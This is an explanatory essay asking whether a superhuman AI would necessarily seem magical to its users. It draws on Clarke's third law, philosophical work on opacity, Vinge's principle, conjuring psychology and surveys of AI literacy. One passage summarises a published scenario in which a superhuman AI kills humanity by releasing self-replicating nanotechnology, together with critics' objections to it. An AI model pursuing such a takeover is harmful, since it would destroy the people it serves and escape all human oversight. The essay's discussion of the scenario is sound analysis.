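# Would an AI More Intelligent Than Any Human Necessarily Appear Magical to Its Users?

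## What does it mean to say that a machine would "appear magical"?

People who say that a machine more intelligent than any human would seem magical to its users usually borrow their wording from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law reads: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Some people apply the law directly to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that a machine that surpassed human intellect would produce knowledge its users could only regard as miraculous. Others answer that whatever is true can be explained, and that people can follow explanations they would never have found themselves. The two sides disagree about minds and machines, but also, perhaps to a large extent, about what the words "magical", "users" and "necessarily" mean.

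### Clarke's third law

Many references trace the law to Clarke's 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. Clarke did too, writing in a 1999 foreword, reproduced in the blog post *Quotes* (2025), that all three of his laws first appeared there. This seems to be wrong for the third law. The biologist Jerry Coyne could not find it in the relevant chapter of the 1962 edition. Coyne asked for help in Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014), and readers found two printings. One is a letter in *Science* of 19 January 1968, headed "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's", in which Clarke argued that interstellar travel would be fairly simple engineering for a civilisation a few centuries past the control of nuclear fusion. The other is a footnote in the 1973 revision of *Profiles of the Future*. Clarke explained there that the French edition had promoted another of the chapter's remarks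 to a "Second Law", and that he had added the third and decided to stop because three had been enough for Newton.

The SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* gives the same order of events. The wording may be slightly older. In a 2009 mailing-list post, *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)*, Jeff Prucher, the editor of the Oxford dictionary of science fiction, mentioned a May 1967 lecture as a possible original source.

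The 1962 chapter already contains the thought behind the law and is the best guide to what Clarke meant. In the abridgement in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke imagines showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. They would marvel at a helicopter's workmanship but would then see how it worked. They would not understand a television set, because they had no mental framework for electron beams. The difference has little to do with complexity. Clarke's best example is two lumps of uranium 235, which are harmless apart but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when brought together suddenly. Clarke supposes that any scientist before the twentieth century, told of this, would have replied, "That's magic, not science."

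Uranium behaved the same way in 1890 as in 1945, but observers in 1945 knew more physics. So Clarke's third law describes how a device looks to a particular observer. The same device can look ordinary to someone else, or to the same person once they learn how it works. Roger Bacon noticed this in the thirteenth century. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* quotes his remark that the "unlearned" take many secrets of art and nature for magic.

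"Magic" is the vaguer half of Clarke's sentence. The SF Encyclopedia's *Magic* reports that the first Oxford English Dictionary defined it as a "pretended art" that supposedly worked through spirits or some occult principle of nature. Hardly anyone in the debate about AI expects users to start believing in spirits. The blog post *No such thing as magic*, on Velcro City, argues that Clarke meant stage magic, where the audience knows there is a trick but cannot see it. That is a guess, and it fits poorly with the uranium example, in which the scientist means that the event is impossible. People naturally use the word for both hidden tricks and impossible events, and the AI debate has added another sense.

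### Three senses of "magical"

A result is magical in the *weak* sense if it surprises people and looks impossible when they first see it. Clarke's 1999 foreword gives the example of a word processor. In 1962, he would have believed that a book-sized object would one day hold a whole library, but he would have protested that no imaginable technology could let him find any word in it instantly and display it in scores of typefaces. Mathematicians had a similar experience on 6 October 2026, when the AI company OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the release shocked even the most adamant sceptics.

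In the *middle* sense, a result is magical if its users have no explanation of how it came about, though they may yet find one. Spectators at a card trick, for example, don't know how it was done, but they are sure there is a method and could learn it from a book on conjuring.

The weak and middle senses can occur separately. Most people who heat soup in a microwave oven could not say how it works, yet they feel no wonder. Conversely, many people refuse to believe that in a room of 23, two people are more likely than not to share a birthday, although a few minutes of arithmetic explains it to them completely.

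A result is magical in the *strong* sense if no human could understand a true account of it, however good the teaching. People dispute whether any human example exists, so an everyday example has to come from another species. A dog arrives at the vet's on the right day at the right hour. The true account involves a calendar and a telephone call, and no amount of training would make the dog understand it. The worry is that people might one day be as unable to understand a machine's results as the dog is to understand the appointment. Some follow the philosopher Colin McGinn in calling such a limit on human minds "cognitive closure", while others hold, with the physicist David Deutsch, that people are "universal explainers" and have no such limit.

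Philosophers of science have terms that nearly match the middle and strong senses. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to an agent X at a given time if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that X could cite to explain what the system did. Because opacity is defined at a particular time, X could learn these elements later, as in the middle sense. Humphreys also defined *essential* opacity, where X's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements, which is close to the strong sense.

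Essential opacity isn't the same as magic in the strong sense, for two reasons. First, Humphreys required knowledge of *all* the relevant elements, but a person can understand how something came about while missing some of them. Second, "impossible" can be read in several ways. Zednik reads it practically, as a matter of limited time, money and computing power, so better tools make fewer things impossible. *Grounds for trust* (2019) goes through other readings and finds, on the face of it, no logical contradiction in an agent surveying every element. On Zednik's reading, a system might be essentially opaque this decade and transparent in the next, whereas magic in the strong sense would not go away with better tools.

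### The result, the reasoning and the machine

Suppose an AI system prints out a theorem with a proof. A user could be baffled by the theorem, the proof, or the machine that produced both, and could be baffled by one of these without being baffled by the others.

The machine is usually the most obscure, though not in every respect. Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that nothing about the training of a network is mysterious. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, and students in a first course often have to program it themselves. The finished network is harder to understand, although *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) notes that it is in one sense open, since it is a mathematical expression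 that anyone with access can write down. People generally lack an interpretation, a way of seeing how the parts of the expression relate to the subject the network is working on. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), following Humphreys, similarly says that nobody can tell how the model represents the phenomenon it is about.

None of this makes the theorem or the proof mysterious. Nobody can trace how a mathematician's neurons produce a proof either, but readers can still read the proof and do not call it magical. A proof can, however, leave out how its author found it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that human authors can help their readers by describing their insights and false starts, while current AI tools are quite opaque about how they solve problems. A reader could therefore follow every line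 of a machine's proof without knowing how the machine found it. Whether that counts as "no account of how the result came about" depends on whether the reader wanted to know why the result is true or how it was discovered.

### Superhuman at what, and magical to whom?

A *superhuman system* is a machine that does better than every human, either in one field only (*narrowly* superhuman), as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, or in all intellectual work (*generally* superhuman). No system as of late 2026 is generally superhuman, so all direct experience comes from narrow cases. Explaining difficult things to people is intellectual work, so a generally superhuman system would also be better at it than any human teacher.

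"The users" covers many different people. Zednik borrows from Tomsett and colleagues a list of the people involved with a system that scores loan applications: the bank teller who enters the data, the back-office employee who acts on the score, the applicant, the earlier borrowers whose records were used in training, the engineers, and the regulator. They need different explanations, and one that satisfies the engineers may be useless to the applicant. Zednik's general point is that a system is opaque only to particular people, not in itself.

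Three kinds of user matter for the question of magic: a layman, an expert in the field, and humanity with all its tools. The last means any human being with as much training as a lifetime allows, drawing on colleagues, libraries, computers and proof assistants (programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof written in a formal language). The claim that a superhuman machine would baffle its users, at least in the middle sense, is close to trivial for laymen, since a television set already baffles them. The claim is far stronger for humanity with all its tools, and a single specialist who understands a result is enough to refute it for that result. The strong sense concerns humanity as a whole, because it requires that *no* human could understand.

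### Finding, checking and understanding

Whether a person could have done something is a different question from whether a person can follow it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* gives the example of deciding whether 13,717,421 is the product of two smaller numbers. Trying the prime numbers one after another takes about five hundred divisions to find a factor, but someone who is told that the factors are 3607 and 3803 can check them on a pocket calculator in seconds. Nobody has proved that such a gap between finding and checking is ever unavoidable, but it certainly exists in practice for a great many problems.

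In a passage quoted in University of Maryland teaching slides, the Victorian economist and logician William Stanley Jevons wrote that probably nobody else would ever know which two numbers he had multiplied to get 8,616,460,799. The mathematician Lehmer found them in 1903. They are 89,681 and 96,079, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying them by hand, which is much easier than finding them.

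Multiplying the factors back together shows that a factorisation is right. There is little more to understand about why it is right, and only the method used to find it remains hidden. With a long proof, however, a mathematician can verify every line and still have no sense of why the theorem holds, and a proof assistant can verify it without any mathematician reading it. Tao treats generating a proof, verifying it and getting people to understand it as separate goals. In August 2026 he wrote that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Dozens of AI-generated submissions had already accumulated on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to check them.

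A reader can get through a proof smoothly without understanding it. Tao argues that a proof can be too polished, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. The awkward passages in a human author's proof show readers where to slow down.

### The three-step argument

The case for thinking that a superhuman machine must appear magical has a simple form:

1. A superhuman system gives results that no human could have produced.
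2. What no human could have produced, no human can explain.
3. What people cannot explain appears magical to them.

The conclusion is that the results of a superhuman system appear magical to people. The opening premise is about finding results, and the middle one moves from finding them to understanding them. No part of the argument is about checking them. "Cannot explain" is also ambiguous. The conclusion is about magic in the middle sense if the phrase means that people have no explanation at present, and in the strong sense if it means that they never could have one.

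The word "necessarily" makes the claim apply to every superhuman machine that could exist, so a single counterexample would refute it. The same counterexample would not refute the weaker claims that such machines would appear magical usually, at first, or to most people. Someone who believes one of these weaker claims may say "necessarily" for emphasis and end up defending more than they meant.

The three steps apply to any result that no human could have produced, so one such result that people do understand is enough to refute the argument. A more cautious claim is only that every generally superhuman machine would produce at least one magical result. One well-explained theorem would not refute that claim. To do so, one would have to show that there could be a machine of this kind whose every result people could come to understand.

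The same result can also be magical to the same user in one sense but not in another. Suppose a machine had printed the two factors of 8,616,460,799 for a Victorian reader who believed Jevons's claim that nobody but him would ever know them. The result would have been magical in the weak sense because of that belief. It would also have been magical in the middle sense for as long as the machine did not show its working. It would not have been magical in the strong sense, because the reader could have learned how to get the result. Solomon Golomb showed in 1996 that a person could have factored the number by hand with the mathematics of Jevons's day.

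## Why would a mind better than ours seem to work miracles?

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", a story by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge about a chimpanzee with computer-amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. When Vinge once tried something similar, the editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, opens with Vinge's account of this exchange. Vinge concluded that anyone who tries to imagine an intelligence greater than human reaches a point where extrapolation fails and the world passes "beyond our understanding".

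In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that machines of greater than human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 and go on to create better ones, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought a really superior mind would differ from ours in deeper ways than speed, although most people pictured a human mind running very fast. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at enormous speed, would add up to a single human insight. The essay ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension.

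### Knowing who will win

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains Vinge's difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who could predict exactly what Deep Blue would play on every move could play the same moves at another board and be as strong as Deep Blue. So nobody weaker than Deep Blue can predict its play move by move, including its programmers, who lost that ability by making it better at chess than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds a necessary qualification, "without machine aid", since anyone with a second copy of the program can run it to see its moves.

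The spectator would still know who was going to win. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a club player with a rating of 2000 and a program with a rating of 2800. The gap is 800, so the exponent is −2, and E = 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games the program should collect about 99 points, perhaps with 98 wins and two draws.

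The formula doesn't include positions or moves, so the expected score is the same whatever the program plays next. Suppose the club player guesses the program's moves correctly half the time, which would be rather good. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing every move in a forty-move game is one in 2^40, or roughly one in a trillion. The player can therefore be 99 per cent sure of the result while having practically no chance of predicting the whole game.

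That confidence can come from ratings, but they summarise games that people and programs have already played, so a machine with no record in a new field has no rating. Deep Blue's programmers could also be confident because, as Arbital points out, they knew the criterion the program used to choose its moves, and so knew the moves would tend towards a win. Users who have no record to consult and don't know the criterion can't predict the moves or the outcome.

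Arbital shows how odd this state of knowledge is with an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a human player writes down a probability for every move that Deep Blue might make. Somebody who knows only the rules could give each of twenty legal moves 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using those probabilities. On any single turn, the player has the same expectations of both opponents, but expects the two games to end very differently. A move that the player thought improbable is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has presumably found something that the player missed.

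People who have learned to react like this seem unlikely to call a strange move a miracle. They take it as a sign that the program is working. A pocket calculator is an even clearer case, since the ten-digit products it displays amaze nobody, though predicting them would require multiplying as well as it does. Yudkowsky notes that even a program less competent than a person overall could surprise people, because it searched among possibilities that people find hard to handle. But in noughts and crosses, people already know perfect play, so no machine can do better or surprise them within the game.

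So unpredictability alone doesn't make a result magical even in the weak sense. The result must also have looked impossible.

### Laws the observer has never heard of

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of bringing in cool river water to run over nearby surfaces. If they had seen a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not have recognised it as a clever solution, because they did not know the facts that make it one. *Strong uncontainability* sets the same example in the tenth century and adds that even someone who had hit on the exact blueprint by chance would not have expected it to cool anything until they learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor.

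An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors until the gas turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and absorbs heat from the room. A medieval reader could have seen every pipe in a drawing of the machine without understanding why it would cool the air. If craftsmen of the time had built one and run it, the cold air would surely have astonished them.

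*Strong uncontainability* generalises from this by induction. Earlier generations did not know all the laws that mattered, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first that did. A machine that had discovered further laws could give its users a complete plan and they would still expect it to fail, like Clarke's nineteenth-century scientist with the two lumps of uranium. This induction is a good argument for magic in the weak sense, and also for magic in the middle sense until someone explains the missing physics.

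The argument is stronger in fields that people understand less well. Human psychology is complicated and full of unknowns, so it would be rash to say what a superior mind could not do there. In chemistry, people know the rules so precisely that they can be confident no agent, however clever, will do certain things. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. It also mentions faster-than-light travel. If that were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody from another star has turned up.

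People in the eleventh century lacked information. *Strong uncontainability* notes that both parties to the comparison are biologically *Homo sapiens*. A patient teacher could have taught the main idea behind air conditioning in an afternoon, using a hand pump, which grows warm as it compresses air, and a wet cloth, which grows cold as it dries. Some people did find early air conditioners mystifying and possibly evil, according to Salvatore Basile on Oxford University Press's blog. But their complaint was partly religious, since they believed Heaven had sent the summer heat, and the engineers who built the machines presumably didn't share their reaction.

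Yudkowsky has also argued that mysteries of this sort do not last. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, in the book's online supplement, recalls that the physicist Lord Kelvin placed the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry" of his day. Kelvin had never seen an X-ray image of DNA or the sliding fibres that contract a muscle. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such ignorance to not knowing how a hidden coin has landed, which is a fact about the observer and not about the coin. Their examples are all of people explaining nature over centuries, so they do not show whether people could keep up with a machine.

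### A story about leftover science

Ted Chiang (2000) imagined human scientists unable to keep up with superior researchers in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story published in *Nature* and written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. The superior researchers are "metahumans" rather than machines, people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them at the embryo stage. Metahumans pass their findings directly from brain to brain by "digital neural transfer", and human journals print second-hand translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. The editors have not received a report of original research for 25 years.

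The remaining human scientists have become interpreters. Some study the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them rather than to make rival products. A third group points portable neutrino detectors at a metahuman collider under the Gobi Desert, though the detectors are also metahuman devices and the scientists don't know how they work. Critics within the story compare this work to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europe.

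Although the story proves nothing, it is unusually precise about what human scientists might lose. They lose priority and most of the joy of discovery, but they keep some understanding. In the story, experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. That work, at least, was magic of the middle sort for a decade. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the ideas themselves, because human brains cannot use the channel through which metahumans publish. A machine that wrote in ordinary language would not create that barrier.

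### Experts who already look like magicians

In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous blogger Expertium argued in 2025 that real people already do things that seem like magic. Trevor Rainbolt can apparently identify Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky, and Jordan from a piece of pavement. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter, with the right number of windows and floors. Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. Expertium reasons that if human intelligence can do all this, a more intelligent machine will surprise people even more.

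Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post disputed most of the examples. The Rainbolt video showed selected successes, and Rainbolt attributes the skill largely to deliberate practice. Strong chess players already hold positions in their heads, so blindfold play is a smaller step than outsiders suppose. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff. Robbers surrounded by police often have good reason to surrender. Several readers asked whether the feats showed high intelligence or only long training in something narrow. One commenter replied that a single extreme skill is still close to normal, but that having all of them together would be different.

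These objections weaken the case that intelligence brings such powers. They do less to weaken the point about people's threshold for magic, which seems right, because the feats do look impossible at first. But each commenter made the feats seem less impossible by explaining how they were done. One also noticed that people's amazement depends on who performs the feat. People are amazed that a human brain can record every window in Manhattan, which everyone knows a camera can do. To amaze them, a machine would have to do something they did not already expect of machines.

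### What more intelligence cannot buy

Critics of the idea that a superior mind could work miracles reply that discoveries require more than intelligence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known list of the other factors in a 2024 essay. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page built around the list, gives five: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or may have to stay involved, and the laws of physics set hard limits. The dispute is over how much each of these would limit what a more intelligent AI could do.

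Yudkowsky and Soares think the need to run experiments would not limit a superintelligent AI much. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from their supplement, suggests that a sufficiently fast thinker could replace a slow test with a faster one, run many rough tests in parallel, rely on simulation, or combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards. They expect such thinkers to be very fast, and *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, also from the supplement, holds that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than human ones.

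Speed helps little with some problems, though. The blogger reggieraye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, observes that if P ≠ NP, some answers that are quick to check have no fast general method for finding them, and this holds for every possible reasoner. A plan with n yes-or-no choices has 2^n versions. If a machine has to search them all, running ten thousand times faster lets it handle only thirteen more choices in the same time, because each choice doubles the number of versions and 2^13 is already more than eight thousand. Good shortcuts do far better on many practical problems, and the conjecture would rule out only a fast method that always works. A machine that found an answer through luck or ingenuity might amaze its users, but they could still check the answer.

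Chaos is another limit. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so twelve collisions multiply it by 5^12, or roughly 240 million. An error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so nobody can predict its path any further. But a reader's comment at Understanding AI points out that people can control things they cannot predict. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Another reader agreed, but complained that Yudkowsky tends to exaggerate what thought alone can do, and cited his 2008 claim that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis.

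The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the same complaint about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a review of the same title. He balked at the point where the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days, because he felt there must be "practical bottlenecks" that nobody had fully accounted for. A commenter said more bluntly that every such scenario comes down to "AI is indistinguishable from magic, we die".

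*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a way to make this less subjective. Forecasters have thought hard about how good AI systems might become, but very little about how hard any particular technology is to build. The paper suggests choosing one technology, making some assumptions about the AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. It also answers the objection that people can no more foresee a superintelligence's actions than a chess beginner can foresee a grandmaster's. If someone showed that a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, it would follow that a billion smarter ones could too, whatever route they took. Like the Elo calculation, this predicts the outcome without predicting the moves.

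This kind of forecast has precedents. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their supplement's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that a scientist of 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the next century's inventions, but they agree that people have sometimes foreseen technologies decades ahead by reasoning from physics.

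The limits are a reason to doubt that a machine could do everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could appear magical. The air conditioner broke no law of nature, yet it would still have amazed people in the eleventh century. The limits are more useful indirectly, because a machine that has to run experiments leaves behind apparatus, samples and measurements that people can study, while pure thought may leave only a conclusion. Users can also rely on the limits to decide which promises to disbelieve, but only where they have the physics right.

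### Before the move and after it

Vinge's Principle supports the first premise of the three-step argument, that a superhuman system gives results no human could have produced. It doesn't support the second, that no human can explain them. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it does, but a much weaker player may be able to explain the moves once they have been made, as many chess commentators do. Professionals failed to foresee AlphaGo's move 37 and then set about analysing it. Likewise, people whose forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis failed may still be able to follow its proof.

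A simple count shows why a winning plan is so much easier to check in hindsight than to find. Suppose each side in a game has twenty legal moves per turn. Over three turns per side, there are 20^6, or 64 million, possible lines of play, and a player searching for a forced win may have to consider a great many of them. Now suppose a machine outputs a winning plan that includes its reply to every move the opponent could make. The reader has to check only the opponent's choices, which makes 20^3, or 8,000 lines, and a competent player can dismiss most of those at a glance. The reduction grows with depth, but so does the number of lines left to check. With ten turns per side, there would be 20^10, or about ten trillion, so an explanation may still be too long for anyone to use.

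Magic in the strong sense needs a further premise about the limits of human minds. Vinge's example of the dog is meant to make such limits plausible, but Vinge also admitted that it is hard to say precisely what a mind so much better than ours would be like. The example of the medieval householder suggests the opposite, since that person could have learned how the air conditioner worked. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that it could not explain to us even after we had seen them at work, just as we could not explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

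## Does technology that people cannot explain look like magic to them?

The last premise of the three-step argument is that what people cannot explain appears magical to them. In the middle sense of "magical", this is true by definition. But people who say that a superior machine would seem magical usually mean that its users would feel an emotion such as astonishment or awe. This is a psychological claim, and some of the best evidence on it comes from conjuring shows and everyday objects such as zip fasteners.

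### What a conjuring trick needs

Psychologists can study the feeling of magic in conjuring, where a performer produces it on demand. Peter Lamont (2017), in *A particular kind of wonder*, describes it as a clash between two convictions, "x cannot happen" and "x happens", in someone who knows they are watching an illusion. When Peter Pan flies across a stage, the audience politely ignores the wires. When David Copperfield flies, the audience looks for wires and sees none, and a hoop passed around his body seems to rule them out. The trick would fail if spectators could still suspect a wire, even without knowing where it was or what held it up, so a vague guess is enough to spoil the magic.

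The feeling also differs from surprise. A spectator who has picked a card expects the magician to find it, and is astonished anyway. Lamont mentions brain-imaging studies, including one by Parris and colleagues, among them the psychologist Gustav Kuhn, in which people responded differently to magic tricks and to events that were merely unexpected. Someone might likewise expect a machine to solve a problem and still find the solution incredible.

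Philosophers disagree about which conflict produces the experience of magic. Jason Leddington (2016), in *The Experience of Magic*, proposed that the spectator has an "alief" that an impossible event is happening. An alief is an automatic response that can go against what a person believes, such as fear when standing on a glass floor they know is safe. Lamont thinks ordinary beliefs are enough, because the audience believes both that Copperfield is in the air and that nothing is holding him up. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Magic, Alief and Make-Believe*, suggests that a conflict between perception and belief may explain most of the experience, and gives make-believe a larger role. *Magic Tricks as Quasi-Miracles* attributes the experience to an incongruity between explanations rather than to dissonance in the spectator's mind. On all these views, a trick that spectators can't explain seems magical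 only if it also goes against some belief or explanation they have.

People have to learn most of these beliefs. A floating person would amaze us more than a floating balloon because we have learned that balloons can float and people can't. Experiments suggest that five-month-old babies can already tell possible events from impossible ones, though some psychologists think the babies were only reacting to something new.

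Knowledge can make a thing seem more magical. Clarke's nineteenth-century scientist would have called an explosion from two lumps of uranium impossible because he knew a good deal of chemistry. A farmhand of the same period, who had heard of dynamite but knew nothing about atoms, might have assumed the uranium was a stronger kind of dynamite.

### Zips and trams

People cannot explain much of what they use every day, and they tend not to realise it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in a 2002 experiment, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding. On such a scale, according to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 7 means a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and 1 means little more than a vague image. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, including zips and can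 openers. For four items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower.

Psychologists call the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil found that it was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

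Later researchers have disagreed about why the ratings fall. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people also lower their rating for one thing after trying to explain something unrelated, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence. But the participants still struggled to explain objects they had used since childhood.

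Rozenblit and Keil didn't ask participants whether zips seemed magical, but it is hard to imagine anyone saying yes. So the third premise, as it stands, is false as a claim about how things look to people. Limiting it to things people know they cannot explain probably would not repair it, because by the end of the experiment the participants knew, or at least suspected, that they could not explain zips, and presumably zips still didn't look magical to them.

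A more promising explanation is that the zip doesn't look like magic because somebody else can explain it. The sociologist Max Weber made a similar point in a 1917 lecture. Tram passengers who are not physicists don't know what makes the tram move, but this doesn't trouble them because they believe they could find out if they wanted to. Weber called a world in which people believe this "disenchanted". Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, point out that neural networks don't fit easily into such a world, since experts admit they do not fully understand why the networks work so well. With a superhuman machine, there might be no expert to ask except the machine itself.

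The history of anaesthesia gives some reason to doubt that technology looks magical just because people cannot explain it. Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s, and for well over a century afterwards there was no agreed explanation of how ether and later anaesthetics made people unconscious. But anaesthesia still became an ordinary part of having an operation. Ether did have some mystique when it was new. Lamont describes how the French conjuror Robert-Houdin appeared to suspend his son in the air and credited the mysterious powers of ether, but reviewers who repeated this explanation often added a sceptical remark.

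### When strangers arrive

Patients given ether already knew what a doctor was, so a harder test would involve people who had never seen anything like the technology in front of them. Something close to that happened in the New Guinea Highlands in the 1930s, when the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy and his companions entered valleys where people used stone tools and had never met a European. For their film *First Contact* (1983) and a book of the same name, Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed elderly highlanders who remembered these encounters.

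Many of the highlanders had taken the strangers for spirits of the dead who had come home. Some thought they recognised dead relatives among the expedition's carriers. So they had a supernatural explanation, drawn from what they already believed about the dead.

They also tested it. One man hid and watched where the strangers went to relieve themselves. Others went to look and concluded that the strangers' skin might be different, but their excrement smelled much like the highlanders' own. Women who slept with the strangers decided that they were men. These conclusions required no knowledge of steel or rifles. The first aeroplanes terrified people, but highlanders were soon helping to stamp the ground flat for airstrips and were eager for the valuable shells the aeroplanes brought, although nobody had taught them how a wing produces lift.

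These witnesses were speaking about fifty years later and knew how events had turned out, so we can't determine from their memories how many days or weeks the change of mind took. Their account of the order of events seems more reliable. People stopped believing that spirits were involved first, and gained a technical understanding of the machines much later, if at all. The aeroplane therefore remained magical in the middle sense after people had stopped seeing it as the work of the dead.

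Captain Cook's death in Hawaii is a more famous and much more disputed case. When Cook anchored at Kealakekua Bay in January 1779, the Hawaiians received him with great ceremony and called him Lono, the name of a god. Four weeks later they killed him. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that they had taken Cook for Lono because he arrived during the Makahiki, the yearly festival of the god's return, and that he became a threat when a damaged mast forced him to come back out of season. Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Cook's deification was a European myth. He thought that the Hawaiians had treated Cook as a chief and that their king hoped for his help in a war against Maui.

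Sahlins replied with a book, but neither man persuaded the other. Whoever was right, the dispute gives little support to the third premise, because neither account depends on the Hawaiians being unable to explain a ship or a musket. Sahlins's account rests mainly on the ritual calendar, and Obeyesekere's on politics, in which muskets would have been useful. Obeyesekere's suspicion may also apply to similar stories, since it is often the visitors who report that the locals took them for gods.

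### Who finds AI magical?

In two survey samples, people who knew more about AI tended to find it less magical (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). In one, 1,006 people chosen to be representative of the United States took a 25-question test about AI, then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with seven statements, including that AI "seems like wizardry" and that it "seems to conjure answers out of thin air". Each additional correct answer was associated with a magic rating 0.09 points lower, a difference of about 0.9 points between a person with twenty correct answers and a person with ten. In the other sample, 1,000 people took a different, 17-question test, and the rating was 0.13 points lower per correct answer.

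The direction of this relation fits the third premise, but the relation is fairly weak. The published statistics imply that differences in knowledge account for about 11 per cent of the variation in magic ratings in the first sample and between 4 and 5 per cent in the second. The article's main text gives no average ratings, so it is unclear whether the least informed participants agreed that AI seems magical or only disagreed less firmly than the others.

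Tully and colleagues mainly studied who wants to use AI. Across 27 countries, people were less favourable to AI in countries with more AI expertise, and most of their comparisons between individuals showed the same pattern. Most people they polled, and all 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company, expected those who know more about AI to want it more.

| Participants | What they rated | Change per extra correct answer |
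|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US residents | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI products (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
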